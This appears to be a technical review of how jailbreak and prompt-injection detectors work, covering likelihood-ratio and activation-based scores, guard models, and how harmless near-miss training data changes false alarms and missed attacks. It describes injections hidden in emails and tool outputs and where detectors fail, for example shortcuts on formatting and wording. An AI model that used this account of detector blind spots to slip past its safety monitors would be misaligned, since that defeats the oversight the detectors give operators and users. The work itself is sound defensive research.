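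Kasa and colleagues also damaged the test texts at random. For the 12-layer discriminative model, they could delete 51% of the words, or replace 32%, before its F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) fell by 10%. For the ratio method, the figures were 38% and 29%. This may be because the ratio adds up evidence from every word, including the random ones. The result is consistent with the CivilComments result, because random damage is different from a shortcut that stops working. Neither is a good substitute for testing against an attacker who chooses words deliberately.

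### Why plain likelihood needs a background model

A detector trained on a single class has no second model to compare its scores with. *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection* (Gangal, Arora and colleagues, 2019) shows why this matters for voice assistants. The assistant in the study handled requests about alarms and the weather, and it needed to notice requests it couldn't handle. The researchers trained a language model only on familiar requests and classed a request as unfamiliar if the model gave it a low probability.

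The probability of a sentence depends on its length and how common its words are, as well as on its subject. Suppose a familiar request has 20 words, each with a probability of about 1 in 20, and an unfamiliar one has 5 words, each with a probability of about 1 in 400. Their log-probabilities are about −60 and −30, so the familiar request looks much stranger.

Ren and colleagues proposed a correction in 2019, in work on DNA sequences. They trained a second model, known as a background model, on randomly altered copies of the same data and divided the first model's probability by the second's. The alterations destroy most of the content but leave surface features, such as common words, largely intact. If a text's probability splits into a surface part u and a content part v, and both models give u the same probability, then

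p(x|main) / p(x|background) = p(v|main) / p(v|background)

and the surface features cancel. In the example above, the background model might give the familiar request's words a typical probability of 1 in 100, and the unfamiliar request's words the same 1 in 400 as before. The log-ratios are then about 32 and 0, which puts the requests in the right order.

Gangal and colleagues adapted the method to text by replacing half the words with random ones, and tried three ways of choosing the replacements. They tested it on 4,590 unfamiliar requests written for the purpose, and on a second dataset from which they had removed some types of request before training. They also fitted a model that used the labels for each type of familiar request to estimate p(x|type), then averaged over the types in proportion to how common they were. The AUROC values below measure how well each score ranks unfamiliar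 requests above familiar ones. A range means that the three ways of choosing replacements gave different results.

| Score | Purpose-written requests | Removed types |
|---|---|---|
| Best uncertainty score from a discriminative classifier | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Plain likelihood | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Likelihood with a background model | 0.94–0.96 | 0.90–0.94 |
| Likelihood using type labels | 0.97 | 0.85 |
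| Type labels and a background model | 0.98 | 0.92–0.96 |

The background model helped considerably on the removed types, but on the purpose-written requests, two of the three kinds of noise made the plain likelihood's ranking worse, and all three increased its false alarms at 95% recall. Bitterwolf and colleagues had similarly uneven results with corrupted images. The correction works only if the alterations destroy the content that should not cancel while preserving the surface features that should.

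A discriminative classifier trained only to sort familiar requests by type came close to the best results, even though it did not model sentences. The detector treated a request as unfamiliar when the classifier's predicted probabilities were close to the usual frequencies of the types, which meant that the request's wording had little effect on the prediction.

Attacks are harder to detect than unfamiliar requests to a voice assistant in at least one way. An unfamiliar request usually has a different subject from familiar ones, but an attack may share its subject and most of its words with a harmless message.

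### Detectors fitted to ordinary text

Researchers began testing likelihood as a defence against jailbreaks in 2023, in the form of perplexity filters. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text on average. For a text of n words,

perplexity(x) = exp[−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ|x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)]

A perplexity filter flags texts whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold. Perplexity uses the average negative log-probability per token, so text length has no direct effect on it. *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* (2023) includes a baseline that sums the negative log-probabilities under the language model GPT-2 instead of averaging them, so longer texts tend to look more suspicious.

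*LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) uses perplexity as a baseline and suggests that jailbreaks may be unlike the data a language model was trained on. That is plausible for an attack full of strange characters, but less so for one in fluent English.

Newer detectors often look for unusual activations instead of unusual words. One common score is the Mahalanobis distance. If h is the list of activations for a text, μ is their average over ordinary texts, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how they normally vary together, then the squared distance is

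D(h)² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

The matrix gives more weight to deviations in directions where ordinary texts vary little. A model may represent a fluent attack unusually even when none of its words are surprising, so this score may catch attacks that perplexity misses.

*TERM* (2026) reports results for a related detector that tracks a language model's internal signals over 32 steps. Its developers set the threshold using only harmless data, aiming for a false-positive rate of at most 5%. The detector flagged 77.3% of attack prompts, with a false-positive rate of 4.36%. A simpler score, based on how widely the model spreads its attention, flagged 75.1%, with a false-positive rate of 5.09%. These false-positive rates would be far too high for a detector used alone, because in a million messages containing 100 attacks, the first detector would catch about 77 and raise about 43,600 false alarms.

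Scores that measure how much a conversation differs from the training data are more useful alongside a guard. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, trained guards on 85,164 labelled conversations and tested them on kinds of failure absent from that data. Their combined detector flags a conversation if the guard classifies it as unsafe or if it looks unlike the training data. Adding two such scores, perplexity and Mahalanobis distance, to the guard raised average recall from 39% to 45% at a low false-positive rate, a larger gain than they got from a guard with 20 times as many parameters.

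The comparison is fair to the guard because both systems had to meet the same limit on false positives, but that limit applied only to safe conversations resembling the training data. An anomaly detector is most likely to raise false alarms on safe conversations unlike that data, so Feng and colleagues include a separate set of 500 safe conversations translated into Swahili. They suggest adding harmless anomalies to the training data so that the detector stops treating them as unusual. This would work best for a service whose harmless traffic changes slowly.

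### Likelihood ratios on unsafe text

Distances between activations can also provide a likelihood ratio. Suppose the activations in each class follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and both classes have the same covariance matrix. Then

log r(h) = ½ [D_harmless(h)² − D_unsafe(h)²]

where each distance uses the average of its own class. A text far from the harmless examples gets a high score only if it is closer to the unsafe ones. This removes many false alarms on unusual harmless text, but it also gives up some of the anomaly detector's ability to flag attacks that resemble neither class.

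Expanding the two squares shows how close this score is to a probe. The terms that are quadratic in h cancel, leaving

log r(h) = (μ_unsafe − μ_harmless)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ h + constant

This is a weighted sum of the activations, as in a linear probe. The ratio method calculates the weights from averages and covariances, while discriminative training fits them to predict the labels. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma to justify a similar approach for models that take both images and text as input. Its two scores are designed to approximate the log-likelihood ratio by comparing activations.

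There is much less evidence for ratios between whole language models. No published experiment appears to have fitted one language model to unsafe text and another to harmless text, then compared their ratio, at a low false-positive rate, with a guard trained on the same examples. The CivilComments experiment comes close, but it covers toxic comments rather than attacks and uses small models without pre-training.

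### What each method costs to run

The main running cost is the number of times a language model has to process each text.

| Method | Extra computation for each text |
|---|---|
| Probe or distance on the main model's activations | Very little |
| Perplexity under the main model | Little, because the main model already processes the text |
| Guard that writes only a label | One pass through the guard |
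| Guard that writes its reasoning first | One pass, plus a further step for each word it writes |
| Likelihood ratio of two language models | Two passes, one for each class |

By a rough calculation, in a model with 8 billion parameters and 4,096 activations per layer, computing a Mahalanobis distance on one layer takes about 17 million multiplications. That is about 0.2% of the roughly 8 billion the model does for each word it reads. A guard of the same size would add as much computation as the main model uses to read the whole text, and a ratio would add twice that.

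The ratio also takes more computation as the number of classes grows. A guard can classify text into ten categories of harm in one pass, whereas the method with class markers needs one pass for each category and another for harmless text. The passes can run in parallel, which reduces the delay but not the total computation. Li, Kumar and Pathak think such classifiers need too much computation to be practical at present, especially with image models that need many passes per class.

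The ratio method also takes longer to train. For 12-layer models on full datasets, Kasa and colleagues needed 5 to 10 hours for the ratio method and 2 to 5 hours for discriminative training on the same eight processors. Two separately fine-tuned language models would also take twice the memory of one, although a single model with class markers avoids this.

A company could reduce the compute needed by using the ratio only as a second check. If a first classifier that takes little compute forwarded 10% of messages, as in the system that Cunningham and colleagues built, running two passes on each of those would average 0.2 passes per message across all traffic. The ratio could correct the first classifier's false alarms, but it could not catch attacks that the first classifier missed.

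## How can harmless near-misses change the number of attacks missed?

A classifier learns what harmless text looks like from the negatives in its training data, so adding near-misses changes how it separates attacks from harmless text. This can reduce misses because the classifier may stop relying on shortcuts, and because the operator may be able to lower the threshold without exceeding the allowed false-alarm rate. But near-misses can also lower the scores of real attacks that resemble them, which causes more misses.

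### Removing shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that separates the training labels but isn't what the labels are about. Suppose 90% of the attacks in a dataset begin with a block of text formatted like a system message, compared with 1% of the harmless texts. Naive Bayes would add log(0.9/0.01), or about 4.5, to the log-odds (the logarithm of s/(1 − s) for a score s) of a text with such a block, and log(0.1/0.99), or about −2.3, to those of a text without one. The lack of a block would therefore lower the log-odds of an attack in plain prose by about 2.3, and the classifier may miss it.

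If the developer adds near-misses until 90% of harmless texts also have the block, both numbers become zero. The penalty disappears, and the classifier must rely on some other difference between attacks and harmless text. This helps only if the data contains a better feature that the classifier can use.

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found shortcuts in the usual way of training and testing probes for AI agents that read emails, files and web pages. The positives were moments when an agent had just read an injection, and the negatives were other moments in the same attacked conversations. They fitted a simple model to four numbers describing the position in the conversation and three describing text lengths. The model had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 without using any of the words in the text. When they compared each attack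 with the same moment in a conversation without the injection, its AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.75.

To fix this, they add to the training data harmless text in the attackers' formatting and attacks with that formatting removed, so formatting alone doesn't determine the label.

### Freeing the false-alarm budget

An operator who allows only a fixed rate of false alarms has to set the threshold above the scores of nearly all harmless texts, so the highest-scoring harmless texts determine the threshold. If many of those are near-misses, training on similar harmless examples lowers their scores. The operator can then lower the threshold and catch attacks that scored just below the old one.

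The gain depends on what share of the allowed false alarms are near-misses. Suppose a classifier is allowed 1,000 false alarms. If 900 of them are questions about chemical safety, learning to pass those questions leaves room for up to 900 other false alarms, so the threshold for flagging can be lowered. If only 50 are, the threshold can barely move, however well the classifier learns them. A service for chemists therefore has more to gain from near-misses about chemistry than a general chatbot does.

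*Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its classifiers resisted attacks much better when their training data included harmless examples generated from written rules. It explains that this was probably because those examples helped the classifiers recognise the harmless queries used to set the thresholds.

### Lowering the scores of real attacks

Near-misses resemble attacks by design, so training on them can lower the scores the classifier gives to both. If the threshold stays the same, the classifier then misses more attacks.

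Resetting the threshold doesn't always solve this. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) added prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, to a guard's training data. These prompts tend to be indirect, as are many attacks that rely on persuasion. The guard learned to discount indirect wording whether or not the request was harmful. It missed more attacks from outside benchmarks even after Karne reset its threshold to a false-positive rate of 1%, so the attacks' scores must have fallen relative to those of the ordinary chatbot messages used to set the threshold.

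Karne concludes that a style of wording becomes a shortcut if it appears under only one label. When only the harmful examples included indirect rewrites instead, the guard flagged far more harmless requests with indirect wording. Near-misses can therefore remove one shortcut but create another, particularly if the training data contains few attacks in the same style.

### What near-misses do to the ratio

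Suppose a developer replaces a share e of the harmless training data with near-misses, and let h(x) be the probability of a text x among them. By the derivation for discriminative training, a classifier with unlimited data would now learn the ratio

r_e(x) = p(x|unsafe) / [(1 − e) · p(x|harmless) + e · h(x)]

Dividing this by the original ratio gives

r_e(x) / r(x) = 1 / [1 − e + e · h(x)/p(x|harmless)]

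The change depends on how much more common a text is among near-misses than in the original harmless data. If near-misses make up 10% of the harmless data, the effect is as follows.

| How common the text is among near-misses | Its ratio is multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Absent | 1.11 |
| As common as in the original harmless data | 1 |
| 10 times as common | 0.53 |
| 1,000 times as common | 0.01 |

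In an invented example, indirect technical questions make up 4% of attacks and 0.02% of ordinary harmless text, a ratio of 200. If half the near-misses are questions of this type, the ratio falls to 0.8. In a classifier trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, their score falls from 0.995 to 0.44. Blunt requests also start with a ratio of 200 but never appear among the near-misses, so their ratio rises slightly, to 222.

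This fall is a mistake if ordinary traffic really contains so few harmless questions of this type. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the original ratio r(x) was already the best score for that traffic. Training on near-misses therefore could not help a perfect classifier catch more attacks at the same false-positive rate, and it might make the classifier catch fewer.

The case for adding near-misses therefore depends on a flaw in the original training data or in what the classifier learned from it. The data may have contained fewer near-misses than real traffic does, so adding them brings the denominator closer to its true value. Or the classifier may have learned the ratio badly from limited data, perhaps by relying on a shortcut. The second reason matters more when near-misses are far more common in training than in use. In the training data for *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an open guard model from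 Astroware AI, near-misses make up about 74% of the harmless examples, which is likely a larger share than most services see.

Real classifiers also lower the scores of texts that never appear among the near-misses, because they use the same parameters for every text. Matched negatives, each built from a particular attack, can limit this. Let x be an attack, x′ its matched negative, and a(x) the activations that a linear probe reads. If w is the probe's list of weights, the difference between the two scores is

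f(x) − f(x′) = w · [a(x) − a(x′)]

The probe cannot use a feature that has the same value in an attack and its harmless near-miss to tell the two apart. Training therefore has to put weight on features that differ between them, ideally the attack itself.

### Why a fall in every score is harmless

Adding more ordinary harmless text also lowers scores, but evenly, because it changes only the proportions of the two classes. Doubling the number of harmless examples lowers a perfect classifier's log-odds by ln 2 (about 0.69) for every text, so a score of 0.5 becomes 0.33. The ranking stays the same, so the operator only has to lower the threshold. Near-misses can change the ranking because they lower some scores much more than others.

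A developer can cancel the even shift in scores by weighting the two classes equally in the loss, as Kale and Vishwanath do. In applications absent from training, their probe flagged fewer attacks without special formatting than a standard probe did at a threshold of 0.5, but it was better at ranking those attacks above matched negatives. Because the classes were weighted equally, the larger number of harmless examples can't by itself explain the lower scores.

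### How misses can rise and fall at once

Whether training on near-misses reduces the number of missed attacks can depend on the threshold the researcher uses. In this invented example, an operator trains a classifier with and without near-misses and sets the same limit on false alarms both times.

| | Before near-misses | After near-misses |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks flagged at a threshold of 0.5 | 96% | 92% |
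| Lowest threshold within the budget | 0.97 | 0.6 |
| Attacks flagged at that threshold | 70% | 90% |

Out of 1,000 attacks, the number missed rises from 40 to 80 at a threshold of 0.5, but falls from 300 to 100 within the false-alarm budget. Only the second comparison matters for this operator, because either classifier would produce too many false alarms at a threshold of 0.5.

Recall improves because the operator can lower the threshold from 0.97 to 0.6 after retraining. A score of 0.97 means odds of about 32 to 1, and a score of 0.6 means odds of 1.5 to 1, so the odds needed to flag a text fall by a factor of about 22. An attack becomes easier to catch if its own odds fall by less than that. The odds of attacks that closely resemble the near-misses may fall by more, so some of these attacks may escape even though total recall has risen. An operator should therefore check recall separately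 for each kind of attack. The operator must also reset the threshold after retraining, because attacks now score lower and a threshold of 0.97 would miss more of them.

### How developers make near-misses

One way to find near-misses is to collect harmless text that a classifier wrongly flags, as is done with images in image recognition. *Constitutional Classifiers* used a variation of this method. It identified harmless topics that an earlier classifier flagged too often, added them to the rules from which a language model generates training data, and retrained the classifier. Preliminary tests suggested that this reduced false alarms.

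Another method is to edit an attack as little as possible. Kale and Vishwanath make two kinds of matched negative. A clean twin comes from the same point in the same task, but in a run without the injection. A look-alike keeps the attack's formatting but replaces the attacker's request with a harmless notice. Deleting an injection shortens the text, so a classifier can still detect the attack by its length. Replacing the injection with text of similar length weakens that clue.

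Developers can also generate near-misses from written rules. *HaloGuard 1.0* divides its safety policy into 2,940 subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, the policy lists words that attacks share with legitimate requests, and the legitimate uses a classifier is most likely to mistake for harm. For arson, these uses include fire investigation and fire-science education. A language model then writes a harmful prompt and a harmless one together, on the same topic and in similar words, but with a different intent. The harmless prompt has one of nine legitimate purposes, such as history, journalism or law enforcement.

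The fourth method is to write harmless prompts in the style of jailbreaks. HaloGuard's developers disguised harmful and harmless prompts in the same ways, such as with role-play and claims of authority, so that a disguise alone doesn't predict the label. Karne used a language model to rewrite 450 ordinary harmless prompts at three levels of directness, using the same instructions as for the harmful ones. With these prompts, unlike the OR-Bench ones, each level of directness includes both harmful and harmless examples.

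### Mislabelled attacks

Developers who collect false alarms for training search the flagged messages, where real attacks are most concentrated. If a classifier flags 100 attacks and 1,000 harmless messages, adding all 1,100 to the training data as harmless without checking them would mislabel every attack it caught.

Some labels remain doubtful even after checking. *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026), which tests models that match images with captions, used other models to find pairs that were supposed to be mismatched. For searches that started from an image, all three annotators agreed that the pair was mismatched in only 51–64% of cases. Text safety has similar problems. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, researchers used a language model to invent new attacks, but found that the supposedly harmless examples it produced were too close to forbidden content. They left this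 data out when training a later set of classifiers.

Suppose a share m of the near-misses are really attacks, distributed like attacks in general. The denominator in the mixture formula is then at least e · m · p(x|unsafe), so the learned ratio can never exceed 1/(e · m). If near-misses make up 10% of the harmless data and 9% of them are attacks, no text can have a ratio above about 111, however blatant it is. The mislabelled attacks don't change the order of the texts, so resetting the threshold is enough to fix this.

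In practice, the mislabelled attacks are unlikely to be typical, because annotators are more likely to mistake an attack for a harmless request when it is subtle. The classifier therefore learns to give subtle attacks lower scores and to rank them lower relative to other requests, and changing the threshold can't correct the ranking.

### Traces of the generator

Language models tend to write cleaner and more explicit prompts than people do. If a model writes the near-misses and people write the attacks, the classifier can learn to treat clean, explicit writing as evidence that a text is harmless. It would then be more likely to miss attacks written with a language model.

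*HaloGuard 1.0* reduces this risk by basing both sides of each pair on the style of real prompts, and by rewriting some prompts to sound less polished. Translation caused a similar problem. An early version of the dataset included translations of only the harmful prompts, and the guard learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. Translating the harmless twins as well meant that each language appeared under both labels.

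Generators also get content wrong. A prompt meant to be harmless can end up asking for dangerous instructions, and a model asked to translate harmful text may write a refusal instead. One refusal in Swahili got past an English-language filter and entered the dataset as a harmless example. The developers use another model to check and rewrite prompts, and a separate filter to find refusals in other languages.

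Matched pairs can inflate test results too. If a harmful prompt is in the training set and its harmless twin is in the test set, a good score may partly reflect familiarity with the topic. HaloGuard's developers keep each prompt, its twin and all their translations in the same part of the dataset.

### Too narrow a pool

Training on near-misses lowers a classifier's scores mainly for text that resembles them. Shire and Kim added 419 near-misses written to their guidelines and retrained two prompt-injection detectors. The stronger detector's false-positive rate on similar handwritten prompts fell from 48% to 0.1%. Its rate on security-related prompts from public collections went from 31.4% to 31.0%, which is well within the variation between training runs. The other detector's rate on the public prompts fell from 46% to 39%, but this change was not statistically significant either.

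Whether training used 100, 200, 300 or 419 near-misses made no consistent difference to false alarms on the public prompts. A larger pool of the same kind raises e but leaves h(x) near zero for most of what real users write. If real users' messages use up the false-alarm budget, such a pool frees almost none of it. A more varied pool might have done better, but Shire and Kim did not test near-misses drawn from the public collections.

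Minimal edits can also be too narrow when several features help determine the label but editors change only some of them. The unchanged features appear on both sides of every pair, so they look irrelevant. For example, a request may be unsafe because it names a dangerous target and asks for working instructions. If editors always replace the target but keep the request for instructions, the classifier may learn to ignore requests for instructions, and so miss an attack that never names its target. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) proves, for a simple linear model, that changing only a small subset of the relevant features can be worse than adding no edited examples.

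More varied edits may help. In *CORE*, Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022) retrieve naturally occurring text and use it to guide a language model's edits. The edited examples were more varied, and classifiers trained on them did better on unfamiliar data than classifiers trained with other ways of adding data. The researchers tested the method on classifying sentiment and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, but not on detecting unsafe text.

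### Changing the weights instead of the data

A developer with too few near-misses can make each one count more in the loss instead of collecting others. For a perfect classifier, giving every near-miss c times its normal weight has the same effect as having c times as many. If near-misses make up a share e of the harmless data, their effective share becomes

c · e / (1 − e + c · e)

A weight of 10 would raise a share of 1% to about 9%. Weights below 1 lower the share, so a developer could use them to correct for near-misses that are more common in training than in real traffic. Reweighting changes e but not h(x), and it adds no information about a kind of near-miss that has no examples in the data.

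Even the change in e may not last in a large neural network. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights affect a network early in training, but their effect fades if the network can separate the classes in its training data. Once a network labels every training example correctly, it can keep reducing its loss by becoming more confident, whatever the weights, so the weights do little to move the boundary between the classes. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain this fading theoretically, using the kinds of solution that gradient descent tends to reach.

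The network has to change its boundary to fit a new near-miss that it labels wrongly, but not when extra weight is put on a near-miss that it already labels correctly. Byrd and Lipton restored some of the effect of weights with L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters. Kale and Vishwanath trained their probe with this kind of penalty, so weights are more likely to work there than in a large guard trained until it fits every example.

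## Do harmless near-misses reduce misses when they are added to training?

Training on near-misses reliably reduces false alarms on similar harmless text, but its effect on missed attacks is less consistent. In the experiments so far, it reduced misses most when the classifier was used in familiar applications and the operator limited false alarms. It sometimes increased misses in new applications or at an unchanged threshold. Few studies report recall before and after adding near-misses at the same false-positive rate, which operators with a fixed limit on false alarms need to know.

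### Early work on toxic comments

The idea predates language-model guards. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon and colleagues (2018) studied a classifier for toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. Words for identity groups, such as "gay", were much more common in toxic comments than in harmless ones, so the classifier gave harmless comments high toxicity scores for containing them. The researchers added harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that used the same words. This reduced the bias and left overall performance about the same, so the classifier raised fewer false alarms on particular comments but did not generally get better at detecting toxic ones.

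In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) asked people to make small edits that changed a text's label, such as turning a positive film review into a negative one. Classifiers trained only on the original reviews did badly on the edited ones, and those trained only on the edited reviews did badly on the originals. Classifiers trained on both did well on both.

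Sen and colleagues (2022) applied such edits to sexism and hate speech in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*. Classifiers trained with the edited examples raised more false alarms on harmless uses of identity and gender words than classifiers trained on the originals. The problem was worst when the edits changed only the words most closely tied to sexism or hate, perhaps because the classifier learned to rely on those words and ignore their context. More varied edits reduced the problem. Wang and Culotta had a better result with automatic edits. Shire and Kim report that Wang and Culotta's classifiers kept performing well on unfamiliar data, while a standard classifier got much worse.

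### False alarms caused by trigger words

Prompt-injection detectors have a similar problem with words such as "ignore", which are common in attacks but also appear in ordinary questions. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) built a test set called NotInject to measure this problem. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of harmless prompts, and kept those that ranked much higher among the attacks. A language model and three people with security expertise then removed words that had little to do with attacks. A language model used the remaining 113 words to write 339 harmless prompts. A third of the prompts contain one of these words, a third contain two and a third contain three.

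Four open detectors each classified fewer than 60% of the NotInject prompts correctly and flagged the rest. Li and Liu compare this with the 50% that random guessing would achieve, but because every prompt is harmless, a detector that never flagged anything would score 100%. Llama Guard 3, a general guard model, did well on NotInject but missed many attacks.

To reduce these false alarms, Li and Liu first trained a detector on 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections. They then gave it every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the detector flagged had become a shortcut. They had a language model write 1,000 harmless texts containing random combinations of these tokens, and added the texts to the training data. This method finds near-misses that are hard for a particular detector, much as hard-negative mining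 does for images.

The resulting detector averaged more than 83% accuracy across attacks, ordinary harmless text and NotInject. Li and Liu report that this is 30.8% better than the best earlier open detector. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the near-misses, because the other detectors had different training data, and the average doesn't show how recall changed. The same language model, given the same instructions, generated both the near-misses and NotInject, so the detector had trained on harmless text very similar to NotInject's prompts.

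Several newer guards do well on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma flag none of the prompts. Qwen3Guard flags none of those with one trigger word and 3.5% of those with three. For Granite, the most affected guard, the rate rises from 1.8% to 10.6%. These results cover only false alarms, so they don't show whether the guards would catch injections containing the same words.

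### The email study

In *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) come closer to testing the effect on misses because they trained detectors with and without NotInject. Their basic detector is a logistic regression on single words and word pairs. The attacks in its data came from LLMail-Inject, a public competition to attack an email assistant, and BIPIA, a benchmark of injections hidden in emails, web pages and other documents.

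This detector flagged 65.2% of the NotInject prompts in the test set when it was trained without NotInject, and 0.6% when its training included other NotInject prompts. On BIPIA, its F1 score fell from 0.770 to 0.730, while its AUROC rose from 0.899 to 0.904. So the detector ranked BIPIA attacks above harmless BIPIA text about as well as before, and the fall in F1 probably came from the position of the new threshold. F1 combines misses and false alarms, so it doesn't show which of them increased.

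Hashmi and colleagues also tried raising the threshold instead of adding near-misses. When they raised it until their LLMail-Inject detector flagged about 5% of NotInject prompts, the detector caught only 36.9% of BIPIA attacks. It was already weak on BIPIA, with an AUROC of 0.57, and the researchers don't report the recall of a detector trained on near-misses at the same 5% limit.

A second experiment does limit false alarms in both cases. It uses a larger system that combines the text detector with other signals, including whether an email asks for an action the user never requested. The researchers set a strict threshold to keep false alarms on NotInject low.

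| | Without NotInject in training | With NotInject in training |
|---|---|---|
| Average F1 over five test sets | 0.038 | 0.451 |
| NotInject prompts flagged | 6 of 113 | 0 of 113 |

This is the clearest example of near-misses freeing the false-alarm budget. The gain would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers measured the budget only on near-misses, which make up a small part of most traffic. They ran this comparison on one split of the data, and the training and test prompts came from a set of 339 written by the same language model.

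The strict system also flagged only 2.3% of the injections in an unfamiliar dataset from NVIDIA. A different version with a looser threshold flagged all of them, but also flagged 28% of NotInject. A general language model with no training for the task caught 75% of the NVIDIA injections and flagged 1.8% of NotInject, although its F1 on BIPIA was lower. A detector based on word counts may need near-misses to learn distinctions that a language model can already make.

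### New sources of harmless text

Shire and Kim's experiment adding 419 handwritten near-misses to the training data shows how far the benefit carries over to other sources. Their two detectors were based on pre-trained language models, DeBERTa-v3 and the smaller DistilBERT. The table gives averages over five training runs of each version.

| | DeBERTa-v3, before | DeBERTa-v3, after | DistilBERT, before | DistilBERT, after |
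|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on handwritten near-misses | 48.13% | 0.10% | 48.43% | 1.23% |
| False alarms on near-misses from public collections | 31.44% | 31.01% | 46.06% | 38.99% |
| False alarms on all near-misses | 38.25% | 18.41% | 47.02% | 23.60% |
| F1 on familiar test data | 0.9882 | 0.9890 | 0.9831 | 0.9833 |
| F1 on new subject areas | 0.9604 | 0.9473 | 0.8886 | 0.8620 |

The researchers aimed for a false-positive rate of at most 10%. Both detectors easily met this target on the handwritten prompts but remained far above it on the public ones. The overall rate halved almost entirely because of the handwritten prompts, so a developer looking only at that rate would overestimate the benefit for real users. The improvement came from the training, not from a change of threshold. When Shire and Kim applied the retrained detectors' thresholds to the original detectors, the overall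 false-positive rate stayed near its original level.

The paper doesn't report attack recall before and after adding the near-misses, but its other figures limit how much recall can have changed. The familiar test data contains 2,070 attacks and 1,848 harmless texts. By a rough calculation, the original DeBERTa-v3 detector missed about 26 attacks and raised 23 false alarms. After retraining, its F1 score implies about 45 errors in total. Recall would have fallen by about one percentage point if all of those errors were misses, and risen by about one point if none were.

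The original DeBERTa-v3 detector already caught 98.4% of the attacks in that data, with a false-positive rate of 1% on ordinary text, so there was little room for improvement. An operator with similar traffic would have few missed attacks that training on near-misses could prevent.

The scores on new subject areas are less encouraging. This test contains 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless texts about medicine, law, finance and computer code. Before retraining, DistilBERT caught about 86% of the attacks and flagged about 7% of the harmless texts. Its F1 score after retraining implies that it caught about 81% of the attacks or fewer, unless it also flagged more harmless texts. Such a drop would be consistent with training on near-misses lowering the scores the model gives some attacks, but the published F1 scores can't confirm it.

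Changing the threshold would not have fixed the false alarms on public near-misses. No threshold gave either original detector an F1 of at least 0.95 with a false-positive rate of 10% or less on these prompts. With F1 at 0.95 or higher, the lowest false-positive rates averaged 22.6% for DeBERTa-v3 and 27.7% for DistilBERT. In one training run, DeBERTa-v3 gave 32% of all the near-misses a score of at least 0.9, as high as the scores of clear attacks.

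Shire and Kim selected the public prompts by topic from three collections of instructions and chatbot conversations, without checking whether a detector flagged them. The original DeBERTa-v3 detector flagged 59% of those phrased as explicit instructions, such as requests to play a role or run a script, and 25% of the others. Phrasing explained more of the false alarms than the source did, but the source still mattered after the researchers controlled for phrasing. The detector flagged 37% of the prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, 18% from OpenAssistant and 5% from Dolly.

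The handwritten prompts aren't simply harder than the public ones. ProtectAI's detector, which the researchers did not train, flagged 41% of the handwritten prompts but only 8% of the public ones. DeBERTa-PI, another outside detector, instead flagged slightly more of the public prompts than of the handwritten ones.

Because Shire and Kim added only handwritten prompts, their results don't show that near-misses in general fail to carry over.

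### Attacks caught in familiar applications

Kale and Vishwanath provide the most detailed evidence about misses. They trained probes on six open language models, with about 8 to 31 billion parameters, to detect injections. The models acted as agents in AgentDojo, a simulation of banking, office, Slack and travel applications, and they collected about 23,000 runs per model. A probe read the model's activations just before each action and estimated whether the agent had just read an injection.

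For familiar applications, the training and test data came from the same four applications but used different tasks. The researchers compared three probes. The standard one followed an earlier recipe. The second used the same data but a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights as the classifier instead. The third used that classifier with matched negatives added to the training data.

For every attack in one common format, the researchers added a clean twin, which is the same moment without the injection, and a look-alike, which is a harmless notice in the attacker's format. Twins and look-alikes together made up less than a tenth of the harmless examples. The researchers also added every other moment from runs without attacks, and versions of the attacks with their formatting removed.

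The table gives the share of each kind of text that the probes flagged at a threshold of 0.5. All figures are medians over the six models.

| Familiar applications | Standard probe | New classifier, standard data | New classifier, matched negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins | 80% | 59% | 17% |
| Look-alikes | 98% | 95% | 11% |
| Harmless instructions to human readers | 90% | 81% | 33% |
| Attacks without special formatting | 98% | 97% | 96% |

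The harmless instructions were everyday requests, such as to bring a laptop to a meeting. No probe was trained on any of them, so the fall in false alarms from 81% to 33% shows that the benefit carried over to another kind of near-miss. The probe still caught almost all attacks without special formatting, so in this setting the large fall in false alarms came with little loss of detection.

To limit false alarms, Kale and Vishwanath set a threshold that would flag 1% of ordinary tool outputs in the training applications. They then measured what share of successful attacks (those the agent carried out) each probe flagged. The standard probe caught 79% and the probe with matched negatives caught 95%. But changing the classifier alone raised the figure to 91%, so the new data accounts for at most 4 of the 16 percentage points gained.

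Even those 4 points are uncertain, because there were only 48 to 163 successful attacks per model. On the same attacks, the new classifier with matched negatives was clearly better than the version without them for only one of the six models.

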